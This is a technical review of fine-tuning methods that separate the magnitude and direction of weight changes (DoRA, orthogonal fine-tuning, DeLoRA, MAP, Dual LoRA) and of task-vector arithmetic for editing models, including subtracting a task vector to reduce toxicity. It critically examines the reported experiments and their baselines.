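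Even a clear win for DoRA would not show whether length or direction produced the effect, because DoRA trains both. Separating their effects would require training the directions with m frozen, training m with the directions frozen, and comparing the results. *DoRA* reports no such ablation. In the closest experiment, Liu and colleagues trained lengths in all the matrices but directions only in the query, key and value matrices. This cut the trainable share of LLaMA-7B from 0.84% to 0.39%, while accuracy fell only from 78.1% to 77.5%. On LLaMA-13B, accuracy fell from 81.5% to 81.3%. The feed-forward layers apparently did not need trainable directions. But without a run that left those layers entirely frozen, we cannot tell whether training their lengths contributed anything.

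### Combinations and later variants

Because BA in the formula can be any low-rank change, Liu and colleagues also combined DoRA with VeRA, which freezes a pair of random low-rank matrices, shares them across layers and trains only small scaling vectors. They tested the combination, DVoRA, on 80 conversational questions, with GPT-4 grading the answers out of 10. DVoRA scored 5.0 on LLaMA-7B, compared with 4.3 for VeRA alone, and 6.0 on LLaMA2-7B, compared with 5.5. VeRA trains so few parameters that adding m doubled the trainable share, from 0.02% to 0.04%, so part of the gain may come from training more parameters.

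QDoRA applies DoRA to a model whose frozen weights are stored in compressed, 4-bit form. Liu and colleagues report that its developers fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on 100,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 500 others. QDoRA's share of exactly correct answers was 0.19 higher than that of QLoRA, the equivalent version of LoRA, and 0.05 higher than that of full fine-tuning. With only 500 questions, chance could easily explain the lead over full fine-tuning but not the lead over QLoRA, which could still reflect the learning rates.

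Qin, Zhang and Xie's BiDoRA (2025) keeps DoRA's decomposition but uses bi-level optimisation, in which one optimisation problem is nested inside another. The only GPT-type model in the paper was GPT-2 Medium, and Lee and colleagues found that the paper, too, lacked a LoRA baseline with a tuned learning rate. DeLoRA separates the magnitude and direction of the change to the weights, so that a single trainable number limits how large the change can become.

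## Fine-tuning that rotates weights or limits the size of the change

DoRA trains lengths and directions together, but methods that fix or limit one of them can test which of the two a task requires. If a model learns a task just as well with the length of each neuron's weight vector fixed, the task did not require new lengths. Keeping the weights close to their starting values tests in the same way whether the task requires a large change.

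### Orthogonal fine-tuning

The best-known method that fixes lengths is orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT), which Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning*. OFT freezes a pretrained matrix W and multiplies it by a trained matrix R:

W′ = RW

Each column of W is one neuron's weight vector. R is orthogonal (RᵀR is the identity matrix), so it can only rotate or reflect these vectors. It applies the same transformation to every vector in the layer, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them.

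To keep R orthogonal throughout training, Qiu and colleagues compute it from a matrix Q that satisfies Qᵀ = −Q:

R = (I + Q)(I − Q)⁻¹

Q starts at zero, which makes R the identity, so training begins from the original model. In two dimensions Q has one free number, q, and R rotates by 2 arctan q, so a q of 0.05 gives a rotation of 5.7°. In high dimensions a full rotation has too many parameters, so R consists of smaller blocks along the diagonal, each rotating its own group of coordinates. For a 128 × 128 matrix, eight blocks have 960 trainable parameters, while LoRA at rank 8 has 2,048.

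OFT fixes the length of the weights but doesn't limit the length of the change. For example, rotating every neuron by 60° produces a change with the same length as W. A constrained version, COFT, also limits how far R can move from the identity.

The case for OFT rests on a quantity called hyperspherical energy, which measures how tightly a layer's neurons bunch together:

HE(W) = Σ 1/‖ŵᵢ − ŵⱼ‖

The sum runs over all pairs of different neurons, and ŵᵢ is the direction of neuron i. Two neurons at right angles have an energy of 1.4 (each pair counts twice), and two neurons 10° apart have an energy of 11.5. The energy doesn't depend on the neurons' lengths, and rotating all the neurons together leaves every term unchanged. Qiu and colleagues hypothesised that the angles between neurons store much of what a model learned in pretraining, and that keeping the energy constant would therefore protect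 this knowledge.

In one test of OFT, Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, learned to draw a particular object or pet from a few photographs. OFT scored 0.632 for resemblance to the real subject, compared with 0.613 for LoRA and 0.614 for full fine-tuning. When fifty people compared images from the three methods, OFT's share of the votes for overall quality rose from 45% after 1,000 training steps to 88% after 10,000. But rotation did not prevent collapse indefinitely. In another example, OFT's images were ruined by step 9,000, while COFT's still looked good.

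### What the autoencoder experiment shows

Qiu and colleagues also ran a small experiment to show that direction matters more than length. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on 1,000 photographs of flowers. Each neuron computed the dot product of its weights w and a small patch x of the image. After training, the researchers replaced this product with either its magnitude, ‖w‖ ‖x‖, or its angular part, cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and x. The network reconstructed the pictures almost perfectly from the angles alone, apart from some distortion of colour, but recovered nothing useful from the magnitudes alone.

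The comparison favours angles from the start because a layer with 64 neurons has 64 different angles for each patch, all of which depend on the patch's content. The neurons' lengths are the same for every patch of every image, so the magnitudes can provide at most one number about the patch, its own length ‖x‖, which is too little for any network to reconstruct a detailed picture.

The experiment is also about activations. It shows that, in one toy network, the angle between a neuron and its input carries most of the information about the input. It does not compare the effects of turning and lengthening a neuron, which is the comparison that matters for fine-tuning. The network is an image autoencoder, so the experiment cannot show how much length matters in a transformer.

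The lengths had some use even for images. Qiu and colleagues suspected that the missing lengths had caused the colour distortion, so they fitted the neuron lengths of a COFT-trained model for one more epoch (one pass through the data). Its FID, an error score for image quality, improved from 30.8 to 30.2. The gain is small, and the extra training may account for part of it.

### Does keeping the geometry protect the model?

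Later papers repeat the claim about hyperspherical energy. *Orthogonal Model Merging* (2026) describes preserving this energy as critical for preventing forgetting. *Reparameterized LLM Training via Orthogonal Equivalence Transformation* (2025) describes preserving it as effective for fine-tuning but too restrictive for pretraining.

The most careful test so far gives this claim little support. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, Li, Lu and Liu (2026) compared six methods, including OFT, LoRA and DoRA, on two language models and an image model. They tuned the learning rate for each method and generally trained with three random seeds. At the largest adapter sizes, all six methods changed hyperspherical energy by less than 0.01% on average, so LoRA preserves it almost as well as OFT, even though it isn't designed to.

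The energy is a poor measure of whether fine-tuning has disturbed the angles, though, because it can stay nearly constant while they change. If one pair of neurons moves from 90° to 85° and another from 90° to 95°, their combined energy rises by only 0.3%. In a layer with millions of pairs, the effects of such changes on the energy can largely cancel out.

To separate magnitude from direction, Li and colleagues also took each fine-tuned matrix, kept its new singular vectors and restored the original singular values. Task scores stayed within one percentage point, so the new magnitudes were not necessary for this performance. But restoring the singular values removed little of the change that fine-tuning had made, only 3–4% of its length for LoRA and DoRA on Llama-3.1-8B. For a random change to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, their theory predicts about 1.6%.

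Preserving the geometry more tightly did not reliably reduce forgetting either. LoRA limited forgetting most consistently, while DoRA usually scored slightly higher on the new task but led to slightly more forgetting.

### Rotation in preference training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It can also make the model's answers too long and cause it to lose knowledge from earlier training. In *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024) found that hyperspherical energy rose in the middle and upper layers during DPO. It changed more when they loosened the term that keeps the model close to its starting point. They concluded that neurons bunching together in direction might be causing DPO's problems, although a looser term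 also allows larger weight changes of every kind.

RoPO applies a shared rotation to the neurons and trains a separate length for each one. The table gives win rates against GPT-4, adjusted to favour shorter answers, on three sets of test questions.

| Model and test | DPO | DPO with LoRA (rank 16) | RoPO | RoPO without trained lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 9.7 |
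| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | 14.7 | 11.6 | 15.9 | 12.7 |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 14.8 | 17.7 | 22.8 | 13.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 10.8 | 10.0 | 11.4 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | 15.4 | 16.5 | 18.6 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, MT-Bench | 20.9 | 13.4 | 26.2 | 16.3 |

Models trained with rotation alone did worse than those trained with ordinary DPO on every test. This is the clearest evidence that a shared rotation can be too restrictive and that lengths can matter. But the lengths make up about a third of RoPO's trainable parameters, so some of the drop may come from training fewer parameters.

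RoPO's lead over DPO is less certain. On MT-Bench with Mistral-7B, RoPO's length-adjusted score was 1.55 times DPO's, but DPO's answers were 1.64 times as long, so the adjustment could account for the whole lead. With Llama-3-8B, the two methods' answers were similar in length and RoPO was still ahead. But MT-Bench has only 80 questions. A later version of RoPO, in *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2025), beat the best competing method on MT-Bench by 1.9 points with Mistral-7B and 4.0 points with Llama2-13B, which amounts to two or three questions.

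Yang and colleagues tested forgetting on Llama-3-8B by teaching it eight commonsense tasks before the preference training. Average accuracy on these tasks was 85.0% before the preference training, 83.8% after DPO, 85.0% after DPO with LoRA and 85.4% after RoPO. Since LoRA prevented nearly all the forgetting without preserving any angles, the small number of trainable parameters may be the main reason both methods reduced forgetting.

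### DeLoRA: a limit on the length of the change

Bini, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *DeLoRA*, limit how far the weights can move and leave the direction free. They start from LoRA's product BA, which is a sum of r rank-one matrices bᵢaᵢᵀ. Dividing each one by ‖bᵢ‖‖aᵢ‖ gives it a length of 1, so the sum has a length of at most r. They then rescale the sum:

ΔW = (λ‖W‖/r) Σ bᵢaᵢᵀ/(‖bᵢ‖‖aᵢ‖)

The length of ΔW can therefore never exceed λ‖W‖, where each matrix has its own trained λ. For a given λ, a higher learning rate turns the components faster but cannot push ΔW past this limit. ΔW reaches the limit only if all the components point the same way, which would make it rank one. If the components are mutually perpendicular, the length of ΔW is λ‖W‖/√r, which is a quarter of the limit at rank 16.

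The weights can move further than the limit implies. A component of length 1 cannot start at zero, so Bini and colleagues subtract a frozen copy of the initial ΔW from the pretrained weights. This shifts the centre of the permitted region, so the distance from the original weights can reach 2λ‖W‖ even if λ stays constant. Training can also raise λ. Bini and colleagues acknowledge that the change could in theory grow without limit, but report that it did not in practice. For LLaMA-2-7B they started λ at 8, which by the published formula would allow a change eight times the length of W.

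In robustness tests, Stable Diffusion was fine-tuned on particular subjects at multiples of each method's base learning rate. LoRA and DoRA deteriorated at four times the base rate, while DeLoRA held up. In long runs, LoRA and DoRA performed best at around 1,000 to 1,400 steps, but their weights kept moving away from their original values. DeLoRA's weights moved quickly at first and then stopped. Sample images from runs of up to 2,600 steps showed artefacts earlier with LoRA than with DeLoRA.

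When Bini and colleagues tuned all three methods, the advantage disappeared. LoRA and DeLoRA both averaged 0.686 for resemblance to the subject, and DoRA averaged 0.687. OFT scored 0.652, below even LoRA at rank 4, which reverses the order in Qiu and colleagues' experiments. DeLoRA did better on language tasks. After instruction training on LLaMA-2-7B, it averaged 41.4% on four tests, compared with 40.7% for DoRA and 40.2% for LoRA. With RoBERTa-base, a small language model, it averaged 85.6 on a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 84.7 for LoRA. Bini and colleagues took both LoRA scores from earlier papers, so differences in tuning could explain gaps of this size.

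Their ablations suggest that a badly chosen limit on the size of the change hurts results. ETHER+, an earlier method, learns the direction of the change but fixes its strength in advance. In a small test with three subjects, training the strength in a simplified ETHER+ instead of fixing it raised the resemblance score from 0.624 to 0.678.

Bini and colleagues ran half of the experiment missing from the original DoRA paper by freezing DoRA's column lengths and training only the directions. The scores changed by 0.002, so training the lengths contributed almost nothing on this task. Freezing them did not make DoRA more robust to high learning rates, and the weights moved even further from their original values. Fixing the lengths does not stop a model from drifting, because a neuron's weight vector can still turn a long way.

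### MAP and Dual LoRA: the same words for other quantities

Si, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *MAP*, object that DoRA has no principled reason to define direction column by column. They treat the whole matrix as one long vector and train two numbers, α and β:

W′ = αW/‖W‖ + βΔW/‖ΔW‖

Here α sets the length of the original weights and β the length of the change. Neither has a limit, so MAP does not test whether direction alone is enough. LoRA can already adjust the length of its change by scaling B, so MAP adds only the ability to rescale W as a whole.

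On LLaMA3-8B, MAP combined with LoRA averaged 85.8% on the eight commonsense tasks, compared with 85.2% for DoRA and 80.8% for LoRA. At rank 4 on LLaMA-7B, it scored 36 points higher than LoRA, but this comparison uses the same suspiciously low LoRA score as the original DoRA paper. Si and colleagues also trained the two lengths and the direction in separate steps. The average was again 85.8%, which is evidence against the idea that learning lengths and direction together is too difficult.

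*Dual LoRA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines magnitude and direction separately for each entry of the weight change. One low-rank product gives the entry's size, with negative values set to zero, and another gives its sign. For example, the change (−0.4, 0.3) has magnitude 0.5 and direction (−0.8, 0.6) in MAP and DeLoRA, but magnitude (0.4, 0.3) and direction (−1, +1) in Dual LoRA, which therefore counts the proportions between entries as magnitude.

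| Method | What "magnitude" refers to | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| OFT | Length of each neuron | Lengths and mutual angles fixed |
| DeLoRA | Length of the change | At most λ‖W‖, with λ trained |
| MAP | Lengths of the original matrix and of the change | None |
| Dual LoRA | Absolute size of each entry of the change | None |

Dual LoRA averaged 80.7% on the commonsense tasks with LLaMA-7B, compared with 78.4% for DoRA. When Xu and colleagues replaced the trained signs with fixed random ones, accuracy fell to 28.6%, or 37.5% with twice the rank. The drop is less informative than it seems because, with random signs, about half the entries can move only the wrong way or not at all, which makes most useful changes impossible. The paper does not report the opposite test, with trained signs and fixed sizes.

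### Accuracy or stability?

Limiting the length of the change mainly makes training more stable. DeLoRA and LoRA performed about equally well on images once both had suitable learning rates, and DeLoRA's small leads on language depend on baseline results taken from other papers. The evidence that DeLoRA tolerates high learning rates and long training is much clearer, although it comes mostly from one image model. Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2025) found a similar pattern in *Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation*, where they limited each singular value of the change. Their method matched or beat other forms of LoRA on language tasks and was less sensitive to training settings. It also reduced forgetting in image models.

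Limiting the total length of a change is still crude protection, because equally long changes can do very different amounts of damage. Li and colleagues undid different parts of each fine-tuned model's change and measured how much of its original ability returned. For all six methods, undoing the part that affected the largest singular values of W reduced forgetting most on average, even in some cases where that part was shorter than the others. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible explanation. In the first attention layer of three language models, the block formed by the top 5% of singular directions is 0.25% of the matrix but accounted for about 20% of a measure of how sensitive the loss is to changes. A short change concentrated in that block could do more harm than a longer one elsewhere. A pure rotation can also disturb these directions, even though it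 preserves every length.

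## Task vectors: adding, subtracting and scaling

DoRA, OFT and DeLoRA control magnitude and direction during training. Task arithmetic instead takes a complete weight change after training, multiplies it by a number and adds it to a model. This makes it easy to vary the magnitude alone and see how the model's behaviour changes.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the method. Let θ₀ be the list of all the weights of a pretrained model and θ₁ the same list after fine-tuning on some task. The task vector is the difference:

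τ = θ₁ − θ₀

The edited model has the weights θ₀ + λτ, where λ is the scaling coefficient. With λ = 1 this is the fine-tuned model, and with λ = 0.5 it is halfway between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights. A negative λ moves the pretrained weights in the opposite direction. The arithmetic works entry by entry, so the models must have the same architecture. In all of Ilharco and colleagues' experiments, the models also started from the same pretrained weights.

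### Addition, negation and analogy

Adding task vectors combines the skills of several fine-tuned models in one model. Ilharco and colleagues tested this on CLIP, a family of models from 2021 that match images to text, using eight tasks such as recognising cars, traffic signs and handwritten digits. Adding two vectors kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialised models. Adding all eight kept 91.2%, compared with 99.4% for a single model trained on the eight tasks together. Coefficients between 0.3 and 0.5 were often close to the best. Vectors for different tasks were nearly orthogonal, though less so for similar tasks, such as two that involve reading digits.

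Negation subtracts a task vector to make a model worse at that task. Analogy combines three vectors to approximate a fourth. If A is to B as C is to D, then τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A) should help with D. Suppose Amazon reviews are labelled but Yelp reviews are not. To judge sentiment on Yelp, one can take the vector for judging sentiment on Amazon, add the vector for plain text prediction on Yelp, and subtract the vector for plain text prediction on Amazon. With the smallest version of T5, a text model from Google, this raised accuracy on Yelp from 88.6% to 89.9%, while training on labelled Yelp reviews gave 91.1%. With the largest version, accuracy rose only from 95.0% to 95.1%. The gains were bigger for images. For example, vectors for real lions, real dogs and sketched dogs can be combined to recognise sketched lions. Analogies of this kind raised accuracy by 3.4 points on average, about as much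 as a hundred labelled examples did.

During fine-tuning on image tasks, task vectors quickly approached their final direction. The accuracy from adding vectors taken partway through training levelled off after a few hundred of the 2,000 steps.

### Subtracting a random vector of the same length

Ilharco and colleagues also tried negation with random vectors, which directly tests whether direction matters. They scaled each layer of the random vector to the length of the task vector in that layer, so the two differed only in direction. They measured accuracy on the task that CLIP was supposed to forget and, to check whether the forgetting was specific to that task, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The table gives averages over the eight tasks for ViT-L/14, the largest of their three CLIP models.

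| Model | Target tasks (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 64.8 | 75.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the target task | 94.0 | 72.6 |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0 | 72.9 |
| Random vector applied | 60.9 | 72.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9 | 16.3 |

The task vector cost 45.8 points on the target tasks and the random vector 3.9, although both cost 2.6 points on ImageNet.

The ImageNet scores are equal partly because of how λ was chosen. Ilharco and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the largest one that preserved at least 95% of the original ImageNet accuracy. Task vectors and random vectors could therefore have different coefficients, and so different lengths. The difference in length does not explain the gap on the target tasks. As λ grew, subtracting a task vector lowered target accuracy faster than ImageNet accuracy, while subtracting a random vector lowered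 both at more similar rates. A long enough change in any direction can ruin a model, but no value of λ made a random vector remove the target skill and spare the rest, so selective removal depends on the vector's direction.

A random vector is still a weak control because it spreads the change evenly over a layer's weights, whereas fine-tuning may concentrate it. Subtracting an unrelated task's vector, scaled to the same length, would be a stricter test of whether the target task's own direction is necessary.

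In experiments by Ilharco and colleagues, gradient ascent, which fine-tunes a model to increase its error, moved CLIP's weights in a useful direction but much too far. It almost eliminated the target skills but also destroyed most of the model's ability on ImageNet. When the researchers moved the weights part of the way back towards their pretrained values, they got better trade-offs than negation gave.

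A model can score low on a task and still retain knowledge of it. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, subtracting the task vector cut accuracy from 76.4% to 2.7%. A model that could not tell the ten digits apart would score about 10%, so the edited model must still distinguish them to some extent and favour wrong answers. Further training may easily recover such knowledge, but these experiments did not test this.

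Ilharco and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-2. They fine-tuned it on highly toxic online comments, subtracted the task vector and ran an automatic toxicity detector on 1,000 generated texts. For GPT-2 Large, the toxic share fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while a random vector left it at 4.8%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, rose from 16.4 to 16.9, the most their rule for choosing λ allowed. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments did worse on both measures, with 1.8% toxic texts and a perplexity of 17.2.

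Toxicity fell less in the smaller versions. The share of toxic texts dropped from 4.3% to 1.8% for GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% for GPT-2 Small. The random vector gave 3.2% for GPT-2 Small, and a difference between 25 and 32 toxic texts in a thousand could easily be chance. Only the two larger versions provide clear evidence.

Negation also works less well on behaviour that a model already shows strongly. Across the image tasks, subtracting the task vector reduced accuracy less where fine-tuning had improved it less. Ilharco and colleagues suggest that when fine-tuning has little to improve, its vector gives a less clear direction, and they recommend using a vector from gradient ascent instead. This is a problem for safety work, where the behaviours most worth removing may be ones the model already has.

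All of these models are small and old by current standards. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) tested skill removal on robot policies, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. In one comparison, all five removal methods reduced the target skill to 0 successes in 20 attempts. But negation removed the target skill and kept the control skill in only two of five pairs of skills. Of the methods that used data from the skills to be kept, one beat negation, but another reduced a control skill to zero successes.

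### Why the arithmetic can work

The simplest explanation treats a model's output as approximately linear in its weights. Let f(x; θ) be the output for an input x, and let J(x) be its gradient with respect to the weights at θ₀, which measures how sensitive the output is to each weight. For a small change:

f(x; θ₀ + λτ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + λτ · J(x)

The added term equals λ‖τ‖ times the dot product of J(x) with the direction of τ. The direction therefore determines which inputs the edit affects and in what proportions, while λ‖τ‖ scales every effect equally. Changing the sign of λ reverses every effect, and the effects of several task vectors add up.

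The approximation leaves out the terms in λ² and higher powers. A network with two layers of one weight each shows how it fails. Let the output be abx, with a = b = x = 1 at the start and τ = (1, 1). The true output is (1 + λ)², and the first-order approximation is 1 + 2λ.

| λ | True output | First-order approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 1.21 | 1.2 |
| −0.1 | 0.81 | 0.8 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
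| −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −2 | 1 | −3 |

For small λ the two almost agree. The output reaches zero at λ = −1. Subtracting more makes it rise again, and at λ = −2 it returns to its value at λ = 0.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested whether CLIP is linear enough for this explanation. They replaced each model with its first-order approximation and applied the same task vectors. On ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP models, accuracy after adding all eight vectors fell from 71.4% to 57.1%, so addition relies partly on terms that the approximation omits. Negation worked better in the linear version, reducing target accuracy to 14.8% instead of 24.0% while leaving ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged. Training the task vectors in the linear version from the start improved both results, to 76.5% for addition and 10.9% for negation.

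Linearity helps, then, but ordinary CLIP models can do task arithmetic without it. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that what the arithmetic needs is weight disentanglement, which means that each task vector changes the model's output only for inputs from its own task. If tasks 1, 2, … have separate sets of inputs D₁, D₂, …, the condition is:

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …) = f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ) for x in Dₜ

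For inputs outside all the tasks, the output must stay at f(x; θ₀). For inputs from task t, the output can be highly nonlinear in αₜ, as long as the other task vectors do not affect it.

They measured how far a model departs from this ideal by adding two task vectors and counting how often its predictions on each task differed from those with that task's vector alone. For CLIP, this error was small near the pretrained weights and rose once the coefficients exceeded 1. Disentanglement also depends on pretraining. ViT-B/32 models fine-tuned from random weights averaged 48.5% accuracy on their own tasks, but adding their vectors gave 5.5%, hardly more than the untrained network's 5.3%.

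Substituting the first-order expansion into the definition of disentanglement shows that adding τⱼ does not change the outputs on task t if τⱼ · J(x) = 0 for every x in Dₜ, as the supplement to *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* proves. This condition requires τⱼ to be orthogonal to the gradients on task t's data, not to τₜ, so orthogonal task vectors can still interfere. Suppose that J(x) = (1, 1, 0) on task t, τₜ = (1, 0, 0) and τⱼ = (0, 1, 0). The two task vectors are orthogonal, but to first order, adding τⱼ changes the output on task t by as much as adding τₜ does.

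Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, get around this by arguing that J(x) points roughly along τₜ. The interference is then about ‖τⱼ‖ ‖J(x)‖ |cos φ|, where φ is the angle between the two task vectors, and one can reduce it by shortening τⱼ or bringing φ closer to 90°. Their method, OrthoReg, adds a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes the columns of each weight change towards right angles with one another and a length of 1. On ViT-L/14, it lowered target accuracy after negation from 18.1% to 16.3% and raised ImageNet accuracy by one point. When they fine-tuned only the attention layers, it lowered target accuracy from 24.9% to 14.7% and ImageNet accuracy by one point. The penalty acts on both lengths and angles, so we cannot separate their effects using these results.

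Liu, Yin and colleagues attribute disentanglement to specialisation, in which a pretrained model uses different neurons for different tasks. They cite the nearly orthogonal columns of CLIP's weight matrices as a clue that it has this property. The clue is weak, since random columns in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal too. By their formula, finding orthogonality raises the probability of specialisation from P(specialisation) to P(specialisation)/P(orthogonality). If almost every large network has nearly orthogonal columns, P(orthogonality) is close to 1 and the probability of specialisation barely rises.

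### Why subtraction is riskier than addition

With one task vector and λ between 0 and 1, the edited model lies on the straight line between two working models, the pretrained one and the fine-tuned one. Song and Zheng explain that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights usually have linear mode connectivity, which means that the loss along the line between them never rises much above the higher of their two losses. This property covers only the points between the models. A negative λ moves the weights past the pretrained model to values that no training run has produced, with no working model beyond them.

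Adding many vectors also extrapolates. With eight vectors and λ = 0.3, the coefficients sum to 2.4, whereas in a weighted average of the pretrained and fine-tuned models they would sum to at most 1. Disentanglement can explain why addition often works anyway. On inputs from task t, a disentangled model behaves as if only λτₜ had been added, so it behaves like a model on the line between two working models, the pretrained one and the one fine-tuned on t.

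Negation does not benefit in the same way. Even if disentanglement were perfect, the output on the target inputs would be that of a model moved backwards along τ, and the definition does not restrict that output. This hardly matters for an image classifier that is supposed to fail at the task, but a language model must still give a sensible reply to a prompt that would otherwise have drawn a toxic one.

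The loss on the target task is also asymmetric around λ = 0. Suppose it equals (1 − λ)² along the line, so that fine-tuning ends at the minimum, λ = 1. Moving from λ = 0 to 1 lowers the loss from 1 to 0 at a decreasing rate, while moving from 0 to −1 raises it from 1 to 4 at an increasing rate. Fine-tuning slows as it approaches the minimum, but negation has no minimum to approach, so deciding when to stop requires a separate control task.

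Adding or subtracting a task vector can damage other abilities. On ViT-B/32, Ilharco and colleagues' fine-tuned models averaged 48.2% on ImageNet, down from 63.4%, and the models with the vector subtracted averaged 60.9%. If the first-order term had caused most of the loss, subtracting the vector should have raised ImageNet accuracy above its original level. Since accuracy fell both ways, much of the damage probably comes from curvature and so grows roughly with λ² while λ is small. The intended effect is initially proportional to λ, so halving a small λ would roughly halve the effect but cut the damage to about a quarter.

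*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) considers language models that have to unlearn one thing after another. It proves that for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, subtracting a task vector (negation) converges, whereas gradient ascent does not, because its gradient stays above a fixed size. Negation is therefore less prone to overshooting in a single edit, but the losses in general ability still accumulate over a series of edits.

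### How far λ can go

Özçelik, de Ruiter and Grisoni (2025), in *Look the Other Way*, measured how the effect and the damage change with λ. They used a small language model that designs molecules by writing them as strings of characters, in which a single wrong character can make the string chemically meaningless. They fine-tuned the model on 10,240 molecules that lacked a desired property, such as a high number of rings, and then subtracted the task vector so that the model would produce molecules that had it. For each λ they generated 100,000 strings. They measured efficacy as the share with the desired property, and general ability as the share that were unique and chemically valid.

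They repeated this for 20 design tasks, with λ between 0.05 and 1. As λ increased, the success rate rose, levelled off, typically at λ between 0.3 and 0.5, and then fell steadily. Validity fell throughout. At λ = 0.5, it averaged 79.0%, down from 95.2%, in a notation that allows several strings for the same molecule, and 59.2%, down from 95.8%, in a stricter notation with one standard string per molecule. Each sweep kept the direction fixed, so magnitude alone determined whether the edit was too weak, useful or destructive.

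Özçelik and colleagues recommend starting at λ = 0.3 and increasing it until the success rate begins to fall. This finds the most effective edit, but by then the model's general ability has declined. Someone editing a model for safety would probably want to stop sooner.

A coefficient of 0.3 also has no fixed meaning, because it means 30% of however far fine-tuning moved the weights. Doubling the length of a task vector would halve its best λ. The model here was an LSTM, an older design than the transformer, and the five properties were easy to calculate. Other models and properties may well show the same rise and fall, but the position of the plateau would probably differ.

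Subtraction still compared well with ordinary fine-tuning on up to 1,024 molecules that had the desired property. Its success rate was 14.1 points lower on average, but its designs were so much more varied that it produced a larger number of distinct groups of successful molecules. With the more flexible notation, it also changed non-target properties less in 32 of 40 comparisons, and 15 of those 32 differences were statistically significant.

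### What a raw task vector contains

A task vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed. Training on toxic comments, for example, may also teach a model to write short, informal English, and subtracting the vector would then remove some of that ability along with the toxicity.

In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) tried to remove such extra content before negating the task vector. They tested their method, DeVec, on LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model. The table gives toxicity scores on two benchmarks, where lower is better, and average accuracy on four reasoning and knowledge tests.

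| Model | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Reasoning and knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Whole task vector subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Unique part subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 and 34.7 |

The bottom row has two accuracies because each toxicity benchmark had its own task vector. Subtracting the whole vector cut toxicity by two thirds on RealToxicityPrompts but barely changed it on ToxiGen, a much less even result than expected from the GPT-2 results. The subtraction also lowered accuracy on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, from 39.0% to 30.1%.

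DeVec compares the toxic vector with the vectors of other fine-tuned models, one weight matrix at a time. The singular value decomposition of each model's change to the matrix gives a matrix U, whose columns are the output directions that the change uses. Multiplying by P = UUᵀ keeps the part of a vector that lies along those directions and removes the rest. Damirchi and colleagues multiply all the models' P matrices together. A direction that every change uses passes through this product unchanged, so it has an eigenvalue of 1. A direction that one of the changes does not use at all has an eigenvalue of 0.

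Suppose that a toxic change uses the output directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), while a change from training on physics uses (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The product has an eigenvalue of 1 for (1, 0, 0), which is therefore shared, and only the toxic change along (0, 1, 0) is unique. Real directions never match perfectly, so Damirchi and colleagues count those with an eigenvalue above 0.85 as shared. For two vectors, the eigenvalues are squared cosines, and this threshold allows an angle of about 23°. If P_shared is the projection onto the shared directions, the unique part is:

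ΔW_unique = ΔW − P_shared ΔW

Researchers compared the toxic vector with seven other fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-2, including models trained on physics texts and on instructions. Subtracting only the part of the vector that remained after this comparison reduced toxicity more than subtracting the whole vector, and did less damage to the model's other abilities.

The smaller part of the vector probably has a larger effect because it can be used with a coefficient of larger magnitude. The shared part seems to limit λ by damaging general ability before the toxicity is gone. Damirchi and colleagues tried coefficients down to about −5, while Ilharco and colleagues had stopped at −1. Accuracy on the control tests still fell eventually, most slowly when Damirchi and colleagues used all the available models to identify the shared part and fastest when they used only two.

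An experiment with CLIP supports the idea that shared directions carry general knowledge. Damirchi and colleagues adapted the model to each of ten image datasets using only task vectors from other datasets, with coefficients tuned on the target dataset. Average accuracy was 61.5% with the shared parts of the vectors, 58.3% with the whole vectors and 55.3% with the unique parts. Subtracting a whole task vector therefore removes some knowledge that is useful for other tasks.

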